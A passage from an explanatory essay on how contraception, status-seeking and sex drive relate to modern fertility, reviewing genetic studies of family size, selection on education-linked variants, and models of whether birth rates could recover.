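But the evidence that risk-taking is responsible is weak. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, repeated the adjustment with 18 other measures in place of risk-taking. With 16 of them, including mobile phone use and the number of falls in the past year, the genetic correlation between male bisexual behaviour and number of children was no longer significantly different from zero. The same reasoning would imply that selection for any of these 16 traits could have maintained the variants.

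The measure of risk-taking was also crude, since it was a single question asking participants whether they would describe themselves as someone who takes risks. Benning and colleagues raise a more serious concern about the measure of bisexual behaviour, which Song and Zhang based on participants' lifetime numbers of partners. It counted 2.2 per cent of all the men as having behaved bisexually, but 25 per cent of those who said they first had sex before the age of ten. Some of these men were probably sexually abused by men or older boys, so the measure may have counted abuse as voluntary behaviour.

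Even the basic genetic correlations may be misleading. If families or regions with certain variants also differ in wealth, religion or customs, a variant can correlate with number of children without affecting it. Benning and colleagues point out that researchers can reduce this problem but have no general way to measure how much of it remains. They mainly criticise the 2024 study, but the same problem could affect the 2021 and 2023 results. *The motivational architecture of sexual orientation across development and evolutionary persistence* (2026) considers antagonistic pleiotropy plausible but concludes that no single evolutionary mechanism explains same-sex orientation.

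### How much of the advantage has gone?

Number of partners is an imperfect measure of sex drive. A married couple who have sex every day for 40 years may have had one partner each, while someone with little interest in sex may have had ten through short relationships. Number of partners also depends on attractiveness, opportunity, religion and how long relationships last. Differences in number of partners are at least somewhat heritable. *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity* (2026) reports that common genetic variants account for about 13 per cent of the variation. But a score that combined the effects of these variants predicted less than 1 per cent of it.

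In *Life without sex*, Abdellaoui, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these problems by studying people who have never had sex. They argue that the number of children people have today is a poor guide to reproductive success in the past, because modern people often avoid having children for reasons that would not lead them to avoid sex. But someone who never had sex would have left no children in any ancestral environment.

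Of 405,117 British people in UK Biobank, only about 1 per cent said they had never had sex. About 19 per cent of the rest had no children. Some of them wanted children and could not have them, so contraception does not explain all of this childlessness. Still, childlessness is now far more common than a life without sex, which is some evidence that the desire for sex has not disappeared along with large families. But having had sex at least once is a poor measure of how strong that desire is.

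Common gene variants accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in lifelong sexlessness among men and 14 per cent among women. Abdellaoui and colleagues also traced one of the variants in DNA from 3,458 ancient Europeans. The version that correlates with sexlessness today made up 87 per cent of copies 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, but only 56 per cent in the past 2,000 years. Selection against it could explain the decline, but so could migration, since farmers and later herders from the steppe replaced much of Europe's earlier population. The variant may also have affected something quite different in the past.

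People with no interest in sex are still less likely to have children, even though fertility treatment and donation now make it possible. Among people with some interest, a stronger sex drive probably increases the number of children much less than it once did, because a couple who want two children can have them whether they have sex once a week or every day. Even before the pill, a stronger sex drive may have given only a modest reproductive advantage to women and to men in stable marriages. The advantage has probably shrunk most for men who would once have had children with several women, although the British data support this only indirectly.

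A stronger sex drive can still lead to more births when contraception fails, or when people use it carelessly or not at all. A stronger sex drive has therefore lost more of its reproductive advantage where contraception is cheap and reliable than where it is hard to get.

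## Status-seeking in modern societies

No single invention separated status from births in the way that contraception separated sex from births. People still compete for respect, wealth and power, yet in most rich countries of the twentieth century those who succeeded had fewer children than those who didn't. Pinker's example of people who put off having children to climb the corporate ladder raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether people still recognise and gain status in settings their ancestors never met. The other is whether gaining it still leads to more children. The answers can differ, since a surgeon with no children may be admired by every other surgeon in the country.

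### Dominance and prestige

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines status as relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly the deference or admiration of its members. People can gain status through dominance, the ability to harm others, or prestige, the ability to benefit them. For example, children give up the swing to a bully because he might hit them, while villagers give the best hunter a good seat by the fire because they like his company, his meat and his advice.

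People tend to fear and avoid dominant individuals, but admire prestigious ones and try to get close to them. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich explain prestige by how much humans learn from one another. A young hunter who defers to an expert gets to spend time with him in return, and can learn by watching him work.

Some researchers think that coercion contributes little or nothing to human status. Many foragers restrain anyone who tries to dominate them, first with criticism and ridicule and eventually with ostracism or execution, and a poisoned arrow lets a weak man kill a strong one. Zeng and colleagues reply that dominance still affects who has influence and who has children. Even infants of six to ten months use size and strength to predict who will get their way. Dominance and prestige also overlap, since an admired leader gains followers who can punish his enemies.

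### Status and children in nonindustrial societies

To find out whether status helped men reproduce, von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine had less effect. The studies measured status by physical formidability (such as height, strength or success as a warrior), hunting skill, wealth or political influence. Their measures of reproductive success ranged from number of wives to number of surviving children.

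The researchers converted every result to a common scale, gave more weight to the more precise ones, and accounted for the recent history that some societies share. When an older study reported only that a relationship was not significant, they counted it as zero, which would tend to make their estimate too low.

The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.31, so status accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Even a correlation this small can give high-status men a substantial advantage. If men in some society had an average of four surviving children, with a standard deviation of three, a man one standard deviation above average in status would have about 0.57 more children than average.

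The effect varied with the measure of reproductive success and with whether men could have more than one wife:

| Measure of reproductive success | Some men have several wives | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of wives or affairs | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Children's chance of surviving | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's qualities, such as her age or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

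High-status men had more surviving children mainly because they fathered more, and only slightly because fewer of their children died. Research on the Tsimane of Bolivia fits this pattern but also distinguishes dominance from prestige. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, dominant men and prestigious men both had more children within marriage than other men of their age, and more affairs. Only the prestigious men also lost fewer children. They tended to marry women who had started having children younger, which probably explains most of their advantage.

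Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no support for the idea that status had little effect on reproduction until farming made some men much richer than others. The idea assumes that our ancestors lived like the many foragers who make decisions by consensus and give their leaders little or no material reward. The effect of status on reproduction was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who grew crops in gardens and 0.18 among those who farmed with ploughs and draught animals. It was 0.29 among herders, but this estimate came from only 15 results and did not differ significantly from the others. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* similarly reports that, across 90 human populations, inequality in number of children hardly depended on how people got their food.

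However, averages can obscure what happened among the highest-status men. Emperors and sultans sometimes controlled access to large numbers of women. Studies of the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers, suggest that reproduction became much more unequal among men as farming spread.

Status is less strongly linked to reproduction in humans than in many other primates. Among nonhuman male primates, the effect of rank on mating success was 0.80 on the same scale, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest several reasons for the difference, including humans' dependence on one another for food and their ability to unite against a bully.

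These results are evidence that having status helped men reproduce, but we are interested in the desire for status. Several of the measures, such as height, have little to do with ambition. Status and number of children may also be linked because healthy men are both stronger and more fertile, or because a man with many grown children gains influence from having many allies. Selection for the desire would also require that men who wanted status more tended to get more of it, and that differences in desire were heritable.

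Even so, weak selection could have been enough. Suppose that the correlation between wanting status and having it was 0.3, and that wanting it affected reproduction only by helping men gain it. In the invented society above, men whose desire for status was one standard deviation stronger would have had about 0.17 more children on average (0.3 × 0.57). Fathers supply only half of their children's genes, so selection on men alone has half the usual effect. With an average of four children and a heritability of 0.3, the average desire would have risen by about 0.006 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.6 in 100 generations if nothing opposed it.

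The analysis covers only men. Women compete for status too, and among the Tsimane their competition is less overt but equally important. Selection may have favoured the desire for status in women directly, because status helped them reproduce. But since men and women share most of their genes, selection for the desire in men could also have strengthened it in women as a correlated response, just as breeding male flies for long eye-stalks also lengthened the eye-stalks of females.

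### The dispute over successful people with few children

*Social versus reproductive success* (Vining, 1986) reviewed evidence that wealthier, more successful and more able people in modern urban societies had fewer children. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and sociobiologists tended to cite this group in support of their theory. Vining considered the usual pattern a serious problem for the idea that individuals use favourable conditions to leave more descendants.

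In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) surveyed a representative sample of French-Canadian men in Quebec. The men's status was unrelated to their number of children. But Pérusse also used how often they had sex to estimate their potential fertility, roughly how many children they might have fathered without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in this estimate. He concluded that successful men would have had many more children than other men if contraception and monogamy had not prevented it.

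This is what we would expect if men still pursued status, status still led to sex, and only the link between sex and children had weakened. But there are good reasons to doubt the 62 per cent figure. It implies a correlation of almost 0.8, far higher than any in the nonindustrial societies, and it appears to be the largest of several estimates. Men may also exaggerate how much sex they have, and high-status men may exaggerate more. Women might also have refused some of these men if sex had carried a greater risk of pregnancy, so we cannot remove contraception from the calculation and assume that everything else would stay the same.

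Stulp and colleagues object to a broader assumption behind such work, that success in finding partners today is a better guide to our ancestors' reproduction than the number of children people have today. Nobody has tested this assumption. Pérusse's result is reasonable evidence that status still helped men find sexual partners, but much weaker evidence of how many children they would otherwise have had.

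### Income, education and childlessness

Vining's pattern has since changed in some countries. To see how, we have to distinguish men from women, income from education, and having no children from having a small family.

Measuring income at a single age could be misleading. A woman who takes five years off work to look after her children may have a low income because of them, while a doctor earns little at 27 and a great deal at 50. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, dealt with this by using Swedish tax registers to add up the incomes, from age 20 to 60, of men and women born between 1940 and 1970.

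Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every age group. Among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income had the most children, but among women born later, those with little or no income had the fewest. Above a certain income, women had similar numbers of children. Much of the relationship between income and number of children came from people without children, who had the lowest incomes. Men and women with two to four children had the highest incomes.

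These incomes include child allowances and parental leave payments, which go mostly to mothers. In his summary, *Income and fertility*, Kolk reports that counting only earnings from work makes little difference for men. It makes a large difference for women, because those who earned more continued to have fewer children until the very latest births he studied. Part of the change among women therefore reflects how the Swedish state supports parents.

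In the Netherlands, the link between higher income and having children has recently become stronger. Van Wijk (2024), in *Higher incomes are increasingly associated with higher fertility*, used registers covering the whole population to compare people's incomes with whether they had a child two years later. He adjusted for age, education, employment, migration background and existing children. In 2008, men in the top fifth of incomes were 1.64 times as likely to have a child as men in the bottom fifth. By 2022, this had risen to 1.89 times. For women, the figure rose from 1.41 to 1.61.

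The increase came entirely from first births. By 2022, men in the top fifth were 3.11 times as likely as men in the bottom fifth to have a first child, up from 2.38. Income made little difference to third and later births, so in the Netherlands it is mainly related to whether people start a family. Van Wijk could not tell how many of the poorer people without children would have them later, so the final difference in family size may be smaller than these ratios suggest.

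Kolk's review of earlier research notes that people with more education usually have fewer children, perhaps in part because studying takes up fertile years without providing the income to support a family. In recent Scandinavian generations, however, more educated men have more children, and education makes little difference for women. Hellstrand, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Growing divergences*, found that first births in the Nordic countries had recently fallen fastest among people with less education. Jalovaara and Miettinen (2025), in *Childlessness trends at different ages by educational attainment for men and women*, used registers of the whole Finnish population and found a general increase in childlessness from 1987 to 2022. These findings do not establish whether selection is acting on gene variants associated with education.

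Men are more likely than women to be childless in most countries. Chudnovskaya and Ueda examined three possible reasons in Sweden: there may be more men than women, registers may miss some fathers, and some men have children with several women while others have none. The third would be a weaker form of the pattern in societies where powerful men have several wives.

Successful people once had fewer children than others, but this has changed. Kolk describes the economist Gary Becker's 1960 suggestion that richer Americans had fewer children because they knew more about contraception and could get it more easily. If so, the difference should have shrunk as contraception reached everybody. Becker later emphasised time instead. An hour with a child costs a lawyer more in lost earnings than it costs a cleaner, so lawyers may choose smaller families. Sweden's subsidised childcare lowers this cost,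 which may help to explain why the relationship reversed there. Van Wijk adds that expensive housing may now discourage poorer people from starting a family at all.

Sweden and the Netherlands are not typical of the world, and even there the data do not show that income causes people to have children. Employers may favour fathers, and poor health may make it harder both to earn money and to find a partner. Income also differs from status, since a respected priest may earn less than a disliked landlord. Tax registers do not record ambition, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish, among people who badly want status, those who delayed having children and failed from those who never tried.

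For men in these two countries, a high income still goes with having children, mainly because so many poor men have none, so it is too simple to say that status no longer helps people reproduce. But the enormous reproductive advantage that men at the top once had has largely disappeared. A man with a hundred times the average wealth could support far more children than an ancient king, but he is likely to have two or three.

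### Do people still recognise status?

The evidence on births shows what happens to people who gain status, but not how people know what counts as status in their own group. Members of a foraging band might admire a good tracker, while academics admire a long list of publications.

Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, finds this ability remarkable. The post is part of a debate about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, but its main argument is about people. Tyre was responding to the claim that selection could not have made people want inclusive fitness, because it can only produce desires for things close to the senses, such as sweet tastes or attractive faces. On this view, such desires would stop promoting fitness when conditions changed.

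Tyre accepts that male sexual attraction responds to specific physical features rather than to fertility itself. A heterosexual man may like unwrinkled skin and long legs, and he doesn't find a woman less attractive when he learns she is infertile. But Tyre cannot draw up a similar list for status, because its markers, which include money, technical skill and victory in war, differ between cultures and keep changing. People compete for reputation on internet forums without ever seeing one another's faces. They also plan for decades to gain status in careers that did not exist when the desire for it evolved. He concludes that selection has at least once given people an abstract, long-term goal.

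In a later clarification, Tyre says that selection did not make people want inclusive fitness, and that his argument does not imply that alignment is easy. He rejects only one explanation of this failure, that selection cannot produce abstract goals at all. Perhaps a sense of status was more useful to our ancestors than a concept of fitness, or easier for genes to build.

Tyre himself wonders whether the success is an illusion, because we may use the word "status" for whatever people turned out to seek. One commenter said that some other primates treat being groomed as a mark of status, but that learning this had not made the commenter want to be groomed. If humans had evolved to seek something slightly different, we might have called that status instead.

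This objection is not decisive, because researchers can identify status without watching what people pursue. In *Human Status Criteria*, Buss, Durkee and colleagues define status as a kind of rank that depends on other people's respect and regard. They studied what raises and lowers it among 2,751 people in 14 countries. With this definition, researchers can ask a man's colleagues how much they respect him, then check whether the things he pursues raise his status. Sometimes they lower it. For example, a man who wins a fight outside a bar may feel that he has proved himself while his colleagues think less of him.

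Buss and colleagues also found criteria for status that may be universal, which makes people's flexibility a little less surprising. Someone who moves to a new country may have to learn which prizes and job titles matter there, but not that people value competence or trustworthiness.

Another commenter thought Tyre had combined four different things: wanting something that people understand only through their knowledge of the world, making long-term plans to get it, having a single purpose that unites everything they do in some part of life, and having a goal that exactly matches something we can define independently, such as inclusive fitness. Tyre's examples support the first two but are much weaker evidence for the last two. The first two are also common in love and family life, as when a couple saves for years before having a baby.

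A manager may want her team to fear her, her old teacher to be proud of her and her neighbours to envy her kitchen. We can call all three status-seeking, but she may have no overall goal for deciding how much of one to give up for another. The difference between dominance and prestige also suggests that status-seeking is not a single motive, since being feared and being admired require different behaviour. Tyre's argument does not depend on a single motive, because it requires only that one of these wishes be abstract, and wanting a distant teacher's respect seems abstract enough.

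In a comment on Tyre's post, Steven Byrnes, who has written about the neuroscience of social drives, explains how such a wish might develop. He thinks the brain innately rewards us for other people's approval, especially that of friends and people we admire. A child first feels this reward when someone smiles at her in person. As she learns more about the world, situations with a similar meaning also become rewarding, so as an adult she can enjoy a kind message from a stranger.

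If Byrnes is right, selection only had to favour a response to approval in brains that were already good at learning, and did not have to give people the concept of status. Such a broad disposition would explain how someone can chase a reputation on a forum although selection never acted on that behaviour. Selection could not have produced a concern for inclusive fitness in the same way, because a child can detect signs of approval at once, whereas a choice's effects on fitness take decades to appear.

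Byrnes's account therefore supports Tyre's observation but weakens the conclusion he draws from it. People can acquire an abstract goal even if selection acted only on something simpler, but it doesn't follow that they could have acquired any goal that would have been useful. People can also get approval without gaining status. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to digital friends that flatter them, which would give them plenty of approval without earning them anyone's respect.

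### Mistaking wealth for rank

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical about how well people recognise status. In *Is Status-Seeking A Context-Neglecting-Value?*, he compares the desire for status with sexual desire, which responds to pornography although everyone knows that pornography cannot lead to children. People feel that they gain status by correcting strangers on the internet, or by supporting a sports star who has never heard of them. They have enough information to see that this is unlikely, but the feeling doesn't change.

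In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, Hanson proposes a mistake of this kind. He suggests that people evolved to judge their rank in a large community by how rich they were. Before the industrial revolution, average wealth differed little between societies for long, so a rich person was usually someone of high rank. Now almost everyone in a rich country has more than their ancestors did, and so feels more important than they are. Hanson compares this to recognising water. If water had always had the same smell and feel, our ancestors could have evolved to recognise it by either, and the difference would appear only when someone came across a liquid that smelled like water but felt like something else.

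According to Hanson, birth rates fell because millions of people now follow strategies that might once have suited those with a chance of becoming kings or queens. A woman who felt she had such a chance might have gained by delaying children while she improved her accomplishments, since a king's children could give her a great many grandchildren. Parents in a similar position might have done better by having fewer children and investing more in each. Hardly anyone who follows these strategies today becomes a king or queen. Hanson later noticed a difficulty with this explanation, which implies that people who do reach the top today should have very large families. He suggests that they may lack some other cue that ancient rulers had, such as being surrounded by people who obey them.

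The idea is ingenious, but Hanson also uses it to explain longer lives, more schooling, less violence and the spread of democracy. All of these accompanied growing wealth, so almost any theory about the effects of wealth would fit them. Comparisons within a country are a better test. If feeling rich makes people put off having children, the poorest Swedes and Dutch should be the quickest to start families, but the registers show the opposite. Hanson could reply that even poor people there are rich by historical standards, but he would still have to explain why those with the least money are the most likely to have no children.

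## Is contraceptive use under selection now?

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, thought that contraception would eventually change what people want. In *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (1953), he argued that reproduction had depended mainly on the sexual instinct, which most people feel more intensely from day to day than the parental one. Contraception had broken the link between that instinct and reproduction. But many people wish for children directly, some much more than others, and those with the strongest wish would presumably have the most children. The wish, much the same as Caplan's baby fever, would therefore become more common with each generation.

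Darwin expected the new instinct to feel like "It is time for me to have another child" rather than a sense that two are too few. He also worried that selection might make this instinct too strong, since sexual desire seemed to him much stronger than reproduction required. He thought that if the wish for children became as intense, population growth would destroy any hope of general prosperity, but that a much smaller change would be enough to maintain the population. He was writing about a time thousands of years ahead, and his reasoning applied only if contraception really did make families smaller.

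The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the prediction famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He quoted a later version, in which Darwin gave the two kinds of people mock-Latin names. *Homo contracipiens* would die out, perhaps after hundreds of generations, and *Homo progenitivus* would replace it. Hardin concluded that asking people to limit their families for the common good is self-defeating, because those who agree have fewer children to pass their attitude on to. He thought this held whether children got the attitude from their parents' genes or from their upbringing.

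Darwin was writing in the *Eugenics Review*. He expected governments to force contraception on some people, and he did not object to this much. His prediction does not depend on these views. But Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, give the history of eugenics, with its forced sterilisations and killings, as one reason social scientists long avoided genetic research on family size.

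The prediction has three requirements:

1. People inherit differences that affect how many children they have.
2. The same differences keep leading to larger families as society changes.
3. This goes on for enough generations to make a noticeable difference.

### Is family size heritable?

R. A. Fisher made an early estimate of the genetic influence on how many children people have, using data on about 2,000 British aristocrats. The correlation between the number of children parents had and the number their offspring had was 0.20. Parents and children share half their genes, so Fisher doubled the correlation and attributed 40 per cent of the variation to genetic differences. Mills and Tropf point out that this is correct only if upbringing, wealth and education contribute nothing to the resemblance.

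Later research has found similar correlations between the family sizes of parents and children, from 0.10 to 0.20, in several countries since the late nineteenth century. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (Beaujouan and Solaz, 2019) reports that the correlation was negligible in most populations without deliberate birth control. If parents mainly passed on a physical ability to conceive, the correlation should have appeared long before contraception. Parents therefore seem to pass on something that affects people's choices, though this could be a religion as easily as a gene variant.

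Twin studies try to separate the two. Kohler and colleagues used the Danish twin registry and, according to Beaujouan and Solaz, found a larger genetic influence on family size in more recent generations, especially those with a wider range of choices in life. The demographer Richard Udry had predicted this. How much a person likes babies matters little when the community decides at what age people marry and how many children are proper, but it matters more when people can choose. In the terms used earlier, choice may reveal hidden variation.

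Studies of twins and other relatives estimate that genes account for up to half of the variation in number of children, according to *Using Polygenic Scores in Social Science Research*. Twins are an awkward group for studying family size, however. They all have siblings, so twin studies leave out people who have none. Fraternal twins may also carry more variants that increase fertility than other people do, because the tendency to have fraternal twins is partly genetic.

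Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, avoided these problems by studying unrelated people who did not grow up in the same home. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more common genetic variants than others. If the pairs who share more also tend to have more similar numbers of children, researchers can estimate how much of the variation these variants account for. The sample was 6,758 British and Dutch women. Common variants accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in number of children among women aged at least 45, and for 15 per cent of the variation in age at first birth.

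The 10 per cent figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the true value could be close to zero or as high as 20 per cent. The estimate is lower than the 20 to 30 per cent that Tropf and colleagues give for comparable family studies. Shared upbringing may inflate the family estimates, and the newer method misses the effects of rare variants.

We can use the breeder's equation to see what a heritability of 0.10 would mean. The Dutch women had an average of 2.25 children, with a standard deviation of 1.20. When the trait is number of children itself, its covariance with number of children is just its variance, so

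*S = 1.20² / 2.25 = 0.64*

*R = 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.064 children per generation*

This rough calculation assumes that men are similar and that nothing else changes. With a heritability of 0.20, the rise would be about 0.13. French women born in 1930 had an average of 2.65 children, and those born in 1970 had 2.0. At 0.064 per generation, selection would take about ten generations to reverse that 40-year fall.

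### Selection for earlier births

Tropf and colleagues also found a genetic correlation of −0.62 between age at first birth and number of children. Women with variants that lead to an earlier first child tended to have more children, so selection should be making those variants more common. Yet the average age at first birth has risen by four or five years since the 1970s in nearly all European countries and the United States.

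The average age at first birth rose even though selection favoured earlier births, because longer education, paid work and contraception raised it much faster than selection could lower it. Only about a fifth of the correlation between starting late and having a small family was due to shared genetic effects. Tropf and colleagues describe the result as the environment overriding evolution. They also mention the possibility that different genetic variants affect the timing of births in different generations. In that case, selection would keep shifting to different variants and have little cumulative effect.

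In 2025, *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reported the same contrast. Selection strongly favoured women who had children early, even as women began having their first child later and more of them entered higher education. Estimates like this may be too low because they leave out people without children, who have no age at first birth. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* combined many genetic variants into a score that predicts a later first birth. People whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.25 times the odds of remaining childless. If 15 per cent of people with an average score have no children, about 18 per cent of those with the higher score would have none.

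### Variants linked to education

Much of the evidence that selection is changing gene frequencies today comes from variants linked to education, each of which has a tiny effect. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the first large search for them, in 2013, covered about 125,000 people and found three variants that together accounted for about 0.02 per cent of the differences in educational attainment. Studies of up to three million people have since found thousands. Researchers add up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects, to get a polygenic score.

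In *Genetic Evidence for Natural Selection in Humans in the Contemporary United States* (2016), Jonathan Beauchamp compared such scores for Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953 with how many children they had. People with higher scores for education had fewer children. Beauchamp estimated that selection was reducing educational attainment by about one and a half months of schooling per generation. Actual schooling rose by far more than that over the twentieth century.

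Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, observed the change directly in 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average genetic score for education fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 in a generation of 30 years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so they thought the full genetic component could be falling two or three times as fast. People with higher scores tended to have children later and to have fewer of them, even among people with the same amount of schooling. Some of the variants must therefore affect fertility other than through years of schooling, or correlate with something else that affects it.

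In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022), David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui tested 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people from UK Biobank. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health tended to predict fewer children. The pattern was strongest among people with lower incomes and less education, and among those who had become parents young. It reversed among older parents, and also when the researchers adjusted for age at first birth. So the selection seems to work largely through when people have their first child.

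Early births do not always lead to a measurably larger family, though. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (2026) examined a score for delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. Men and women with higher scores had less education and had their first child earlier. The score's association with number of children was not statistically significant in either sex.

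All of these scores may partly reflect the differences between families and regions that Benning and colleagues warned about, rather than the effects of a person's own genes. Parents who carry variants linked to education also pass on money, books and opinions about when to have a baby. Comparing siblings largely avoids this problem, because chance determines which of their parents' variants each sibling inherits, but it requires very large samples. Studies such as Beauchamp's also include only people who lived long enough to give a DNA sample and were willing to do so.

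Mikhailova reports that evidence from people's actual education is also conflicting. In one survey of 9,452 women in 27 EU countries, those with higher education expected to have more children, though they may not end up having more.

### Why these are not genes for contraception

*Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023), by Mathieson and colleagues, is the largest genetic study of family size described here. It covered 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome associated with number of children or with childlessness. An earlier search by Barban and colleagues had found only three for number of children. The 43 are related to the timing of puberty and menopause, age at first birth, sex hormones and endometriosis, a disease that can make it hard to conceive. In one gene, *ARHGAP27*, variants associated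 with more children were also associated with a shorter reproductive lifespan.

A study that measures only how many children people have cannot distinguish variants that affect contraceptive use from variants that increase family size in other ways. It will associate a variant with larger families whether the variant protects against endometriosis, makes people sociable so that they marry young, or makes them careless with contraceptive pills. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* explains that researchers are also more likely to find common variants than rare ones. They can therefore miss a variant because strong selection keeps it rare.

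Using contraception is also different from having a small family. A couple may use it for 20 years to space out four children, and a couple who never use it may be unable to conceive. Darwin accepted that American births were apparently rising fastest among people who practised contraception, which would have defeated his argument if it had lasted. Births can also fall without modern methods. In Japan the birth rate declined for decades before the government approved the pill in 1999, and in Albania it fell sharply between 1960 and 1990, before contraception became legal in 1992. In *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?*, Aitken (2024) concludes from these cases that contraception allows people to have small families but is not the main reason they want them.

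Wherever people who use contraception have fewer children than those who don't, there is selection, in the Price equation's sense, against using it. But none of these studies measured inherited differences in readiness to use it. The genetic evidence is about when people have children and how many they have.

Selection on the motive Darwin had in mind is plausible, but the evidence for it is equally indirect. Mills and Tropf report research in which part of the genetic influence on family size was related to people's motivation to have children. Darwin's prediction requires such a link, though motivation in this research includes weighing costs and plans as well as longing for a baby.

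### Has birth control weakened selection?

Some biologists expect nearly the opposite of what Darwin expected. Henneberg and Rühli (2026) argue in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* that birth control has reduced the heritability of family size almost to zero. When most couples stop at one or two children, those who could have had ten gain no advantage from that ability, and fertility treatment helps some couples who would once have had none. Harmful mutations that reduce fecundity, the physical ability to have children, would then accumulate. Aitken hypothesises a similar long-term decline in fecundity.

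Henneberg and Rühli measure the opportunity for selection by dividing the variance in number of children by the square of the mean. This ratio was 0.26 in a nineteenth-century Polish village and only 0.10 among Polish schoolteachers in 1978. But there were just 31 teachers, and people in one profession probably resemble one another more than people in general do. The same calculation for the women whom Tropf and colleagues studied gives 0.28 in the Netherlands and 0.34 in Britain, slightly more than in the village, even though families had become smaller.

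The molecular estimates also do not suggest a heritability of zero, although they do not rule out a very low one. The advantage may have shifted from people who can have many children to people who want many or who start early. This would be consistent with both Darwin's prediction and a slow loss of fecundity.

Henneberg and Rühli also project that biological childlessness will rise from about 5 per cent in 1900 to 35 per cent in the next century and 100 per cent by about 2300. The projection depends on assumed values for the number of genes involved, the mutation rate and the speed at which selection weakens, and they acknowledge that other values would change the results. The figure of 100 per cent is hard to believe, because couples who can conceive without a clinic would have an advantage whenever treatment was expensive, unsuccessful or unavailable. Their evidence that infertility has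 already doubled is also weak because, as they admit, researchers have measured it in different ways.

### Could birth rates recover?

According to Aitken, United Nations projections assume that every country's birth rate will eventually settle slightly below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. Oskar Burger and John DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, argued that demographers should not take this for granted, because people who keep having large families contribute more to later generations. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, dropped the UN's assumption for countries with low birth rates and instead used a model in which children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In their model, birth rates rise again and the world population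 exceeds the UN forecast.

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014), by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist, models a population in which people adopt lifestyles partly from their parents and partly from others. If only one new lifestyle with small families appears, it spreads at first, but the birth rate later recovers as people whose parents resisted that lifestyle make up more of the population. If such lifestyles keep appearing, the birth rate can stay low indefinitely.

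A high-fertility group's future share of the population depends heavily on whether its children keep its fertility pattern. In an invented example, one tenth of a population averages 3 children per woman, the rest average 1.6, and people marry within their group. The table shows the high-fertility group's share of the population if all its children keep its pattern, and if 30 per cent of them adopt the majority's pattern instead.

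| Generation | All children keep the pattern | 30% adopt the majority pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 28% | 14% |
| 3 | 42% | 17% |
| 4 | 58% | 19% |
| Long run | Nearly 100% | 36% |

If *p* is the group's present share and *k* the proportion of its children who keep the pattern, its share in the next generation is

*p′ = 3kp / [3p + 1.6(1 − p)]*

After four generations, the population average rises from 1.74 children per woman to 2.41 if all the group's children keep the pattern, but only to 1.87 if 30 per cent of them leave. In the second case, the group's share levels off when its extra births only make up for the children it loses. The population average is then 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which happens to be replacement level. If the group loses more than about 47 per cent of its children, its share cannot grow, however small it is at the start, because fewer than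 1.6 children per woman remain in the group.

The correlations of 0.10 to 0.20 between the family sizes of parents and children are compatible with such rapid change, because a weak correlation in a whole country could occur even if a small minority passes on its way of life very reliably. Suppose that the number of children within each group varies with a standard deviation of 1.2, about as much as in the British and Dutch data. The variance within groups is then 1.44, while the difference between the groups adds only 0.18 (0.1 × 0.9 × 1.4²). Even if every child kept the pattern of their group, the correlation would be only about 0.1, since most variation would be between families in the same group.

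Darwin thought the pill's most conspicuous effect might be the growth of religions that forbade it, because their members would have the largest families and most children adopt their parents' creed. But Beaujouan and Solaz note that religious attendance and belief fell steadily in France among people born between about 1915 and 1954, even though practising Catholics often had very large families. Too many of their children left the Church, or stayed but had fewer children than their parents did.

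The group's behaviour can also change. Suppose that everyone in the invented group still follows its pattern, but after two generations that pattern falls from 3 children to 2.2. After four generations, the group then makes up 42 per cent of the population instead of 58, and the population averages 1.85 children instead of 2.41. The Hutterites were once the standard example of a people with very large families, but their number of children per woman has fallen a lot since the middle of the twentieth century.

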